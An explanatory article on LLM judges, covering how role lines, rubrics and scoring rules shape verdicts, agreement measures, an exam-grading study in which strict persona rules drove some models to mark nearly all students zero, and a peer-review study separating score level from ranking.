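# How Role and Content Type Shape the Verdicts of Language Models Used as Judges

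## What does it mean to give a model judge a role?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a text written by a person or another model, along with instructions, and returns a verdict. Companies use LLM judges to screen posts, check summaries against their sources and grade chatbots. Researchers use them to decide which of two systems gives better answers. The instructions, or prompt, usually open with a role line, a sentence stating what the model is supposed to be, such as "You are a content moderator". The rules that follow the role line and the kind of text under review also affect the verdict. One prompt usually sets all three at once, so separating their effects takes care.

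Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, express a model's judgment as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text to judge, C is the context around it (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and E is the verdict. The role line is part of C, so the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else. Because the verdict is drawn from a probability distribution, the same prompt can yield different verdicts on different runs. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) collected 30 verdicts per response from each of two small models, for 1,000 chatbot responses.

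### Why models took over so much of the rating

Before 2023, people graded generated text either with formulas or with human raters. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. They are fast, but a good answer to an open question can score low because it shares few words with the reference. Human raters read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using strong chat models in place of human raters and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". They said its advantages were that it scales and that the model can explain its verdict.

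Human labels cost much more than model labels. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators spent 242 hours rating outputs on 30 tasks, time that the project valued at about $48,500. Simpler labels cost far less, but the gap remains. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about eight cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. Model judges can also be faster. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model judge labeled 522 support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators and came closer to an expert auditor's labels on almost every measure.

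In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 research papers on text generation. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the LLM judge against human judgments.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human raters with model judges when the stakes are low and the property being rated is clearly defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

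### Scores, choices and labels

Verdicts come in three common forms. A pointwise score rates one text alone, on a scale such as 1 to 10. A pairwise choice names the better of two texts, often with a tie as a third option. A label sorts a text into a category, such as safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect, or supported or unsupported. Some judges also rank longer lists, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) calls list-wise judgment.

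Each form has drawbacks. In pairwise judging, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of competitors, since six chatbots make 15 pairs for every question and twelve make 66. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A label is the easiest verdict to act on but discards the most information, because a comment that barely breaks a rule gets the same label as one that grossly breaks it.

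### The parts of a judge prompt

The appendix of Zheng and colleagues contains the prompt that became the template for later judge prompts. Its pairwise version begins with the role line, which asks the model to "act as an impartial judge". It then tells the model to evaluate two assistants' responses to a user's question and choose the one that follows the instructions and answers the question better. It also lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. This list is a basic rubric (a written list of criteria), with no description of what good or bad accuracy looks like.

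The scoring rules follow the rubric. They are the part of a prompt that governs how findings become a score or label. Here, the judge should compare the answers and explain itself before deciding, and should ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The scale has three values (A, B or tie), and the output format is a letter inside double square brackets, so that a program can extract it. The question and the two answers come last. The single-answer version has the same role line and six factors, but the judge gives a number from 1 to 10.

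A further version gives the judge a correct answer, called a reference answer, to compare against. Zheng and colleagues tried it on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the count fell to 6, and with a reference answer it fell to 3. GPT-4 had also written the reference answers, in a separate step, so it could solve such problems, but seeing a wrong solution misled it. Both improved prompts also cut the six factors down to correctness and helpfulness, so the change in rubric may explain part of the drop from 14, but not the drop from 6 to 3.

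Scoring rules can vary while everything else, including the role line, stays the same. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gave judges the same task and the same pair of answers under three sets of instructions. The standard set asked for the better response, the strict set made any material error of fact or instruction-following grounds for rejection, and the "evidence-first" set told the judge to check factual support before choosing.

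Researchers still use the template. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the pairwise prompt almost word for word. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) kept the impartial judge and the six factors but asked for a yes or no on whether the assistant had succeeded at its task. Other prompts add a persona, which is a role line that gives the judge an identity, temperament, expertise or political outlook. The judge in *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese appeal rulings, is "a senior legal expert in the Chinese judicial system" and scores four dimensions from 0 to 5.

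Researchers often treat the role line as a fixed part of the judge prompt. When Fu and Liu (2025) tested variations of their prompt in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, they changed the rubric and the output format but not the role, because it is "generally static".

### One wrong dose, three roles

Suppose a user with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. The reply is warm and well organised. It sympathises, suggests rest and water, explains how to space the doses, and gives the daily maximum as 8 grams. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams, and twice that can cause serious liver damage.

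A moderator has to decide whether this reply breaks a rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The verdict therefore depends on the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model built for this work, gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating, which most other sites would have no reason to look for. The moderator prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) limits the model to the labels that the policy defines. If the policy for our chatbot covers only threats, slurs and sexual content, the moderator should pass the reply, even if it can detect that the dose is wrong.

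A factuality checker has to decide whether the reply is true, or whether a given source supports it. These are separate questions, and it is easy to write a prompt that confuses them. Gu and colleagues reproduce a template in which the judge answers yes or no to whether an article supports a sentence. If the article were a leaflet with a misprint, the 8-gram claim could be supported but false. Without a source, the checker can rely only on what the model learned in training. If the checker is given the correct maximum as a reference answer, the job is simple and the reply fails.

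A quality assessor has to decide how good the reply is, which depends on several qualities. Suppose it uses the six factors from the 2023 prompt and gives 9 for helpfulness, 10 for relevance, 1 for accuracy, 9 for depth, 9 for creativity and 10 for detail. The plain average is 8 out of 10, despite the 1 for accuracy. The prompt neither calls for a plain average nor rules it out. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their method combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure and largely neglects safety.

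Side by side, the three prompts might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Moderator | Factuality checker | Quality assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role line | You are a content moderator | You are a fact-checker | You are an impartial judge |
| Task | Does the reply break the policy? | Are its claims true? | How good is the reply? |
| Rubric | No threats, slurs or sexual content | Every claim must match the facts | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, detail |
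| Scoring rules | One breach means violation | One false claim means fail | Weigh the factors together |
| Scale | Pass or violation | Pass or fail | 1 to 10 |
| Reference answer | None | Adult maximum is 4 grams a day | None |
| Output format | One word | One word and the claim at fault | A short explanation and a number |
| Text judged | The paracetamol reply | The paracetamol reply | The paracetamol reply |
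| Verdict | Pass | Fail | 8 |

The three judges reach different verdicts because they answer different questions, and none has made a mistake so far. The content type also differs, if that term covers both the kind of text and the property being judged. The text is a chatbot reply in every case, but the property is rule-breaking, truth or overall quality. Replacing the moderator with the fact-checker changes nearly every row of the table, not just the role line.

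The same example can also produce real errors. If the moderator's policy included a rule against dangerous health advice, passing the reply would be wrong. It would also be wrong for the factuality checker to pass the reply when it has been given the 4-gram figure, and no difference of perspective would excuse that. The quality assessor's error is harder to identify. A judge that noticed the false dose but let five high marks outweigh it has followed a poorly designed prompt, while a judge that never noticed the false dose has misjudged one of its own criteria. Both can give an 8, so the score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies with the judge or with whoever wrote its instructions. Under the strict rule described earlier, an 8 would be indefensible in either case.

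Anyone who reads a verdict without its prompt may misunderstand it. "Pass" from a moderator means the reply broke none of the listed rules, but a patient, or a hospital buying the chatbot, could easily take it to mean the advice is safe to follow.

### Measuring agreement

Finding a judge's errors requires an outside standard, usually ratings from people who answered the same question. Suppose people score five chatbot replies from 1 to 10, and two LLM judges score them too.

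| Reply | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score offset is the average signed difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. Judge A is always one point low, so its offset is −1. Judge B's differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0, so its offset is 0 even though it is wrong about four of the five replies. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the differences without their signs, which gives 1 for Judge A and 0.8 for Judge B.

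Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. A common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Judge A puts all five replies in the human order, so its correlation is 1. Judge B swaps replies 2 and 3, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Judge B's errors are smaller, but only Judge A's can be eliminated by adding the same amount to every score, in this case one point.

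Labels need a different measure. Suppose people flag 10 of 100 comments as abusive, and a judge also flags 10, 5 of which are the same. The judge and the people agree on 90 comments, the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. A judge that passes every comment without reading it also agrees with people on 90, so raw agreement does not distinguish the two judges. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that two raters would reach by flagging at random at their own usual rates. For the judge that flags 10 comments, c is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, about 0.44. For the judge that passes everything, c is 0.9 and kappa is 0.

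Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is about 0.45 for the judge that flags 10 comments. It also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.

Correcting for chance agreement matters in real data. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared several people's coding of research papers with the lead authors' consensus. The coders matched the consensus 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions and only 69% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Kappa was nearly the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52, because chance matches are rarer when there are more options.

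People also disagree with each other, and the rate at which they agree on the same items is the human baseline. Zheng and colleagues measured it with 58 raters, mostly graduate students. On votes where both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, which is the well-known figure, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Two random judges would agree on 50% of those votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 66% of votes and the humans agreed with one another on 63%, against a chance level of 33%. GPT-4 matched the human baseline in both cases.

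## Is it the role's name that changes the scores, or the rules that come with it?

People who want a tougher LLM judge usually give it a tougher role and add a sentence or two on how to mark, so either change could explain a fall in scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on university exams that human graders had already marked, and found that the added sentences caused most of the drop.

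### Two exams, each marked twice

The main exam was a practical test in computer vision. Its 570 students wrote code for three questions worth 35 points, plus bonus work that the study left out of its figures. Twenty graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair marked each submission independently. The study measured the LLM judges against the average of the pair's two totals.

The two human graders in each pair differed by 2.61 points on average, which is the human baseline. The average difference ranged from 0.85 points for the closest pair to 3.55 for the furthest apart, and on one paper the two totals differed by 24.1 points.

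Comparing a judge with the average of two people flatters the judge, because averaging cancels part of each grader's error. If graders' errors are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve, a third human would miss the average by only about 2.26 points (2.61 × √1.5 ÷ √2). Habibullah and colleagues therefore added a harder test. For each student they computed

d = ½(|J − G₁| + |J − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

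where J is the judge's total and G₁ and G₂ are the two graders' totals. If the average d is below zero, the judge disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge in the study, had an MAE of 1.64 and an average d of −0.54, so it passed both tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an MAE of 2.43, also under the baseline, but its average d was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That puts it about level with a human grader.

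The study tested 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings. It used seven closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, and 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models ranged from 7 billion to 480 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The default prompt contained one exam question, its rubric, a breakdown of the points for each item, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's code, about 22,000 characters in all. It also included one of five personas: neutral, lenient, rigorous, exacting or strict.

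### Three sentences and 14 failures

The strict persona has three sentences, and only the first, "You are a HARSH teaching assistant," assigns a role. The other two are scoring rules. The judge must "award the MINIMUM defensible score" whenever a task is unfinished, has bugs or departs from the rubric, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The three sentences make up about 1% of the prompt.

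With the neutral persona, the 17 open models had MAEs between 2.85 and 7.49. All were worse than the human baseline, but Habibullah and colleagues counted them as usable because their errors were under the cut-off of 8 points, roughly three times the baseline. With the strict persona, 14 of the 17 exceeded the cut-off. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave practically every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 points, while the human graders' average was about 26 out of 35.

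The cut-off is a convention, and two models were close to it. Gemma-3-12B failed with an MAE of 8.77, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed with 7.92. Most of the models that failed had much larger errors. MAE rose from 3.51 to 24.52 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 5.66 to 21.02 for the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. Across the 17 models, size did not predict how much the error grew. The two largest stayed usable, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so either their size or Alibaba's training could explain this.

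The rigorous and exacting personas tell the judge to apply the rubric precisely, but contain neither of the two rules. Of the 13 open models that received all of these versions, 11 moved past the cut-off with the strict persona, two with the rigorous persona, and two with the exacting persona. This suggests that the rules change the scores, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the personas differ in several words.

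### Taking the preamble apart

Habibullah and colleagues then kept both rules word for word and changed only the adjective in the role line, to STRICT, RIGOROUS or FAIR. On each of five models, the best and worst adjectives differed by 0.94 to 2.15 points of MAE, and no adjective was consistently the worst. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a higher MAE as a "fair" assistant (18.55) than as a "strict" one (16.41). Mistral-Small-24B still had an MAE of 25.05 when the role line called it fair.

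The reverse test replaced the adjective in the neutral role line with "harsh" and added no rules. MAE rose by 0.03 to 0.76 points on the same five models.

Finally, they kept the HARSH role line and added the rules one at a time on three models. The figures are mean absolute errors (MAEs) in points out of 35.

| Model | Neutral persona | HARSH role line alone | Plus minimum-score rule | Plus no-partial-credit rule | Plus both rules |
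|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The role line alone added less than 2 points of error to each model, and the two rules together added another 11 to 20. Which rule added more error depended on the model. For Mistral and Llama, the ban on partial credit by itself raised the MAE to 26.04, which is what a judge gets by giving everyone zero.

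The role line alone still pushed the MAE of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-8B past the study's cut-off of 8, though both started just below it. MAE also doesn't show the direction of the change. Without any rules, the word HARSH made Mistral mark almost 3 points lower (its score offset went from −2.41 to −5.33) but made Llama mark about 4 points higher (from −5.15 to −0.94).

The ban on partial credit also contradicts the rubric, which awards partial credit, and it depends on whether the code runs. The judges couldn't check that directly, because the study removed all program output from the submissions and executed nothing. Some marks may therefore have been lost because a judge followed a bad instruction, as the quality assessor did when it let five high marks outweigh a dangerous dose. But following instructions can't explain giving everyone a zero. The human average of 26 means that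 most of the work deserved most of its marks, and neither rule tells a judge to take points off code that works.

The experiment also had no configuration without a role line. The neutral persona reads "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", so it already includes some strictness. The results therefore show the effect of swapping one role line for another, or of adding rules to it, but not the effect of giving the judge a role at all.

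### Changing the character without the rules

Few other experiments isolate the role line. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an informal note by Overton from the University of Idaho, came close by accident. Overton had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, rate explanations written by four models on nine criteria, and found the ratings too lenient. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, telling the judge to be a "harsh but fair evaluator" and to revise its answer if necessary, but not how many points to deduct for which faults. Averaged over the nine criteria, scores fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale, depending on which model wrote the explanations, and became more spread out. Ratings for relevance hardly moved from 5.00. The coherence rating of gpt-oss's own explanations dropped from 4.86 to 3.63, which Overton could not explain.

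Overton saw the wider spread as an improvement, but the test covered only 400 items and had no human ratings, so the extra spread could equally be noise. The original prompt already told the judge to be "very critical", so this comparison, too, is between a strict prompt and a stricter one.

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used activation steering to change the judge's character without changing the prompt or rubric. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered questions in one character, such as evil or optimistic, and again in the opposite character. They then added the average difference to the model's activity while it graded short school answers. On two Qwen models, none of the seven traits moved the average score by more than 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, steering away from "evil" raised the average score by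 0.233.

So a change of character with no new rule can move scores by almost a quarter of the scale, at least in one model. Wu and Henriksson used the same steering multiplier for every model without rescaling it, so gpt-oss-20b may have been steered more strongly than the others. Models wrote all the student answers and no human marked them, so the shifts are measured from the unsteered judge's scores and don't show whether steering made the marking more or less accurate. Steering a model also differs from adding a sentence to its prompt. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only rules can change a score. The shifts were 2.5 to 3 times larger on English answers than on science answers, which Wu and Henriksson attribute to science rubrics leaving less room for interpretation.

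Personas can also make very little difference to accuracy when the task leaves almost no room for judgement. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, the correct answer and a student's answer, and asked only whether the student was right. They compared six personas with a prompt that had no persona, using 64,824 verdicts for each combination. Qwen3-14B, limited to a quick verdict, was right 89.51% of the time without a persona and between 89.32% and 89.40% of the time with each of the six, even though the personas were full of rules such as "If uncertain, lower the score."

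Weaker judges' results varied more with the persona. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.79% to 76.59% when acting as a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit, presumably because it accepted wrong answers that showed some understanding. Phi-4-mini, when allowed to reason at length, fell from 87.61% to 75.70% as a "highly critical academic reviewer". Because these personas combine a character with rules, Laddha and colleagues' results don't show which part caused the drops.

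Both this study and the exam study tested Llama-3.1-8B. On quick right-or-wrong verdicts, the critical reviewer persona left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.67%. On the exam, the strict persona made it give everyone zero. The two personas were worded differently, but the tasks also differed. The exam rubric consisted largely of partial credit, which a strict judge could withhold, while a yes-or-no question with the answer supplied offers none.

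Other studies change how harshly models judge by changing the rules, with little or no use of a character. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) found that a baseline prompt could be too harsh because it withheld credit for partly correct ideas, and added a second policy that credits valid mathematics even when the notation or wording is poor. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), moving from a basic prompt to a long, detailed one cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

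### How the marks disappeared

A high MAE can come from different kinds of marking. With the strict persona, Gemma-3-27B had an MAE of 11.55 but gave no zeros on the first question. GLM-4-32B had a lower MAE, 9.66, yet gave 273 of the 570 students zero on that question. To tell such cases apart, Habibullah and colleagues counted how many students with a zero on the first question still received points on the second. The judge marked each question in a separate call, so a zero on one could not directly influence the next.

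They sorted 19 models, the 17 open ones and two of Google's, into three patterns:

- **Blanket zeroing** (five models): the judge gave many students zero on the first question, and at least 85% of those students got zero on the second as well.
- **Selective field collapse** (five models): zeros on the first question were common, but more than half of the students who received one still got points on the second.
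- **Uniform severity** (nine models): zeros were rare, and the judge marked everyone down to some degree.

The selective pattern came with a contradiction between scores and explanations. Both human graders gave one student full marks, 12 out of 12, on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored the same answer 0, though its written explanation listed items worth 10 points. Habibullah and colleagues checked this model's zeros by hand and found that 20% had explanations that awarded some credit. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figure was 43%.

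Habibullah and colleagues tested whether the low marks come from conflicting instructions in the prompt, with the score following the ban on partial credit and the written explanation following the rubric's list of points. If so, removing the point-by-point breakdown should ease the conflict and raise the marks. Instead, the error grew on all five models tested, by between 0.15 and 6.42 points. With the neutral persona, the same removal added at most 0.85 points, so the shorter prompt was not the cause.

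The breakdown may have kept the scores up by giving the judge non-zero numbers to add together. That fits the result, but nobody has tested it. Removing the breakdown was not a clean test of the conflict either, because the main rubric, with its partial credit, stayed in the prompt. On the second exam, the removal clearly hurt only two of the five models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B switched to giving whole submissions zero. Habibullah and colleagues describe the mechanism as "classified rather than explained", which seems right, because they can say what each judge did with the marks but not why the same three sentences affected the models differently.

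### The same preamble on other models and another exam

The strict persona reduced the closed models' accuracy much less. On the computer-vision exam, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's MAE from 1.86 to 2.75, GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 3.54 to 5.17. None came near 8, the cut-off for usable results, but that cut-off is lenient. GPT-5.5 went from better than the human baseline to clearly worse, and its average mark fell by 2.6 points out of 35, enough to change some students' grades. The tests that separated the role line from the rules used only open models, so it is unknown which of the two affected the closed models.

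The second exam, from a machine-learning course at the same university, had 1,038 students, 49 graders, a scale of about 65 points and a human baseline of 5.13. Habibullah and colleagues ran 162 configurations on it and raised the cut-off in proportion, to 15.7. The results of the tests on individual sentences were similar to those from the first exam. The word "harsh" without the rules changed MAE by at most 1.2 points on any of five models, while the ban on partial credit led Llama-3.1-8B to give 98% of students zero.

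The full strict persona's effect on accuracy changed between the exams. The persona lowered the average mark from all 17 open models, but mean absolute error rose for only ten of them and fell for the other seven. For example, it lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B's average mark by about 12 points on both exams. On the first, the model had already been under-marking by 2.70 points, so the drop took its offset to −14.91 and tripled its error. On the second, it had been over-marking by 10.44 points, so a similar drop took its offset to −1.55 and halved its error, from 11.12 to 5.58.

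This was the general pattern. With the neutral persona, 13 of the 17 models under-marked the first exam and 15 over-marked the second. On the second exam, the more generous a model was with the neutral persona, the more the strict one tended to reduce its error. The correlation between a model's offset with the neutral persona and its change in error with the strict one was −0.73, leaving out Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped marking. Someone who tried the strict persona only on the second exam could easily have concluded that it makes Qwen3-Coder-30B a better judge, and then used it on the first.

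A lenient persona can do as much harm as a strict one. With the lenient persona, Google's cheap Flash-Lite model over-marked the second exam by 17.80 points on average. But leniency doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a lenient role moved average scores on two tasks by less than 0.1 points, while a strict role lowered them by 0.754 and 0.613 points.

### Repairing the judge

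The obvious fix is to delete the two rules. Habibullah and colleagues also looked for ways to protect a judge when an instructor leaves them in. They tested two changes to the procedure on four models, using the first 100 students.

One change was to mark each row of the rubric in a separate call and add up the results, in the hope that a judge would be less likely to dismiss a small, concrete item than a whole question. This cut GLM-4-32B's MAE from 8.90 to 5.01, but the other three models stayed above 20. The other change was to mark each question twice, with the strict and the neutral persona, and have a third call settle any differences using the rubric. This brought all four models back to roughly the level they reach with the neutral persona alone, at three times the cost.

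Training worked far better. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open models, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks as the target. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on 322 students whose work was not in the training data. On the first exam, the trained models' MAEs were between 1.75 and 2.01, compared with a human baseline of 2.83 for those students. On the second, they were between 3.29 and 3.53, compared with 5.19.

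After training, the sensitivity to personas nearly vanished. The strict persona had raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's MAE on the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81, but after training the MAE was 1.89 without that persona and 1.85 with it. Across all five trained models and both exams, none of the three harsher personas added more than 0.32 points of error. The lenient persona added at most 0.39, except for Qwen3-Coder-30B, where it added up to 1.81.

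What the models learned partly carried over to new material. Models trained only on the first exam cut their average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36, and training only on the second cut the error on the first from 5.54 to 3.57. Both exams came from one university and involved marking code, so it is unclear how far this would extend to, say, essays or another institution's rubrics.

A trained judge gives almost the same marks whether or not its prompt forbids partial credit. These two courses needed that steadiness because their rubrics award partial credit. But a course that wanted all-or-nothing marking could not get it from this judge by changing the prompt, and would probably have to retrain it on papers marked that way.

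## Does a stricter role change the ranking or only the level of the scores?

A judge that marks every reply one point too low, like Judge A in the earlier example, gets the level of the scores wrong but their order right. Mean absolute error, the main measure in the exam-grading study, does not separate these two kinds of error. In the most extreme cases, the strict exam graders gave everyone in a class zero, which left no ranking. In less extreme cases, stricter prompts have usually changed the level much more than the order.

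### The arithmetic of level and order

Suppose a judge gives four papers scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a stricter prompt lowers each score by 1.5, to 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The papers keep their order, so the rank correlation between the old and new scores is 1. But if the pass mark is 6, the number of papers that pass falls from three to one.

Subtracting a constant is a simple case of a more general rescaling:

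A' = aA + b

Here A is the original score, A' is the new one, a stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores, and b raises or lowers every score by the same amount. In the example, a is 1 and b is −1.5. Rescaling changes the gap between two papers from A₁ − A₂ to a(A₁ − A₂). If a is positive, the gap keeps its sign, so the higher-scoring paper still scores higher.

The formula aA + b puts a judge's original scores A on the human scale when a = σ(H)/σ(A) and b = μ(H) − aμ(A), where H stands for the human scores, μ for an average and σ for a standard deviation. If people gave the four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gave them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the human average is 5 and the judge's is 6.5. The human scores are twice as spread out, so a is 2 and b is 5 − 13 = −8. The judge's rescaled scores are then 2, 4, 6 and 8, the same as the human scores.

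Now suppose people gave the same four scores in the order 4, 2, 8 and 6. The averages and spreads are the same, so the formula again produces 2, 4, 6 and 8. The score offset is zero, but every paper's score is still off by two points. No positive value of a can fix this, because the judge ranked the papers in the wrong order.

### Ten prompts, 7,083 papers

The largest test of this distinction uses papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 submissions to the 2024 conference, using ten prompts. They compared each rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the average rating from the paper's three to five human reviewers.

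Five of the prompts form a series. The first tells the model to act as an ICLR reviewer and gives it the review form. The second adds guidelines on checking evidence and methods, and the third adds rules on conduct and ethics. The fourth changes the role to Area Chair, the senior academic who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. The fifth adds information about past scores and an instruction to give lower scores. The other five prompts use a separate form and vary the tone or depth of the review.

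| Prompt | Score offset | Standard deviation of differences | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Reviewer, with guidelines | 1.397 | 1.160 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Reviewer, with guidelines and ethics | 1.399 | 1.148 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Area Chair | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and marking down | 0.052 | 1.183 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
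| Standard tone | 1.330 | 1.127 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
| Critical tone | 0.748 | 1.146 | 1.115 | 0.403 |

With the reviewer prompts, the model's scores were about 1.4 points too high. The Area Chair prompt removed most of that offset and cut the MAE from 1.577 to 0.942. The rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, slightly below its value with the third prompt, which the Area Chair prompt builds on.

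The standard deviation of the differences also barely changed, which suggests that the Area Chair prompt worked much like a flat deduction. A rough calculation, assuming the differences follow a bell curve, supports this. Subtracting 1.26 points from every rating from the first prompt would give an MAE of about 0.94, the same as the Area Chair prompt's. The two prompts may still have ranked the papers differently, because Qin and colleagues report only how well each ranking matches the human one, and two different rankings can match it equally well.

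The change in level can't be attributed to the title "Area Chair", because the prompt changed several instructions at once. It asked for a rigorous, conservative review, set conditions for any rating of 6 or more and stricter ones for 7 or more, and told the model to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided. Qin and colleagues did not test the title and these rules separately. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that metareviews (the summaries that area chairs write) tended to be harsher when they were written entirely by a model. This fits the idea that the job itself encourages strictness, but writing a metareview is a different task from rating a paper.

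The fifth prompt shows that a closely matching average does not guarantee an accurate ranking or accurate individual scores. It told the model that the typical mean rating at large conferences is around 5.0 to 5.5, and instructed it to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. The offset fell to 0.052, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321, the lowest of the ten, and the MAE was slightly worse than with the Area Chair prompt.

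Unequal deductions may explain the worse ranking. A paper with a preliminary score of 7 that loses two points ties with a 6 that loses one. The prompt also placed promising but imperfect papers mostly between 4 and 6, which leaves few whole numbers to tell them apart. But this prompt, too, changed several things at once, and Qin and colleagues did not test them separately.

### When criticism does affect the order

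The critical-tone prompt allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same form and scale as the standard prompt. It instructed the model to examine assumptions, missing evidence and exaggerated claims sceptically, but not to lower scores mechanically. The offset still fell from 1.330 to 0.748, while the rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.423 to 0.403.

The effect was different for soundness, which the model rated from 1 to 4. Of the ten prompts, the critical one had the lowest MAE (0.348) but also the lowest rank correlation (0.229, compared with a correlation of 0.348 for the standard prompt). Selecting a prompt by MAE would therefore have favored the one that ranked papers by soundness least accurately.

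None of the ten prompts ranked the papers especially well. The best reached a rank correlation of 0.423 with the human ratings. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a much smaller language model, to predict those ratings from the text, and it reached 0.607 on papers held out of its training. Because SciBERT learned from this conference's own ratings, it may have picked up the reviewers' habits as well as their standards. Even so, its result shows that the papers contain information about the human ranking that the prompts did not capture.

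Other studies also find larger effects on the level of scores than on their order. In *Beyond Consensus*, the strict role lowered the scores of essays and summaries but had no statistically significant effect on their ranking. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the rubric fixed and varied the tone of the surrounding text from rude to deferential. Eight models rated the relevance of 3,498 passages to search queries.

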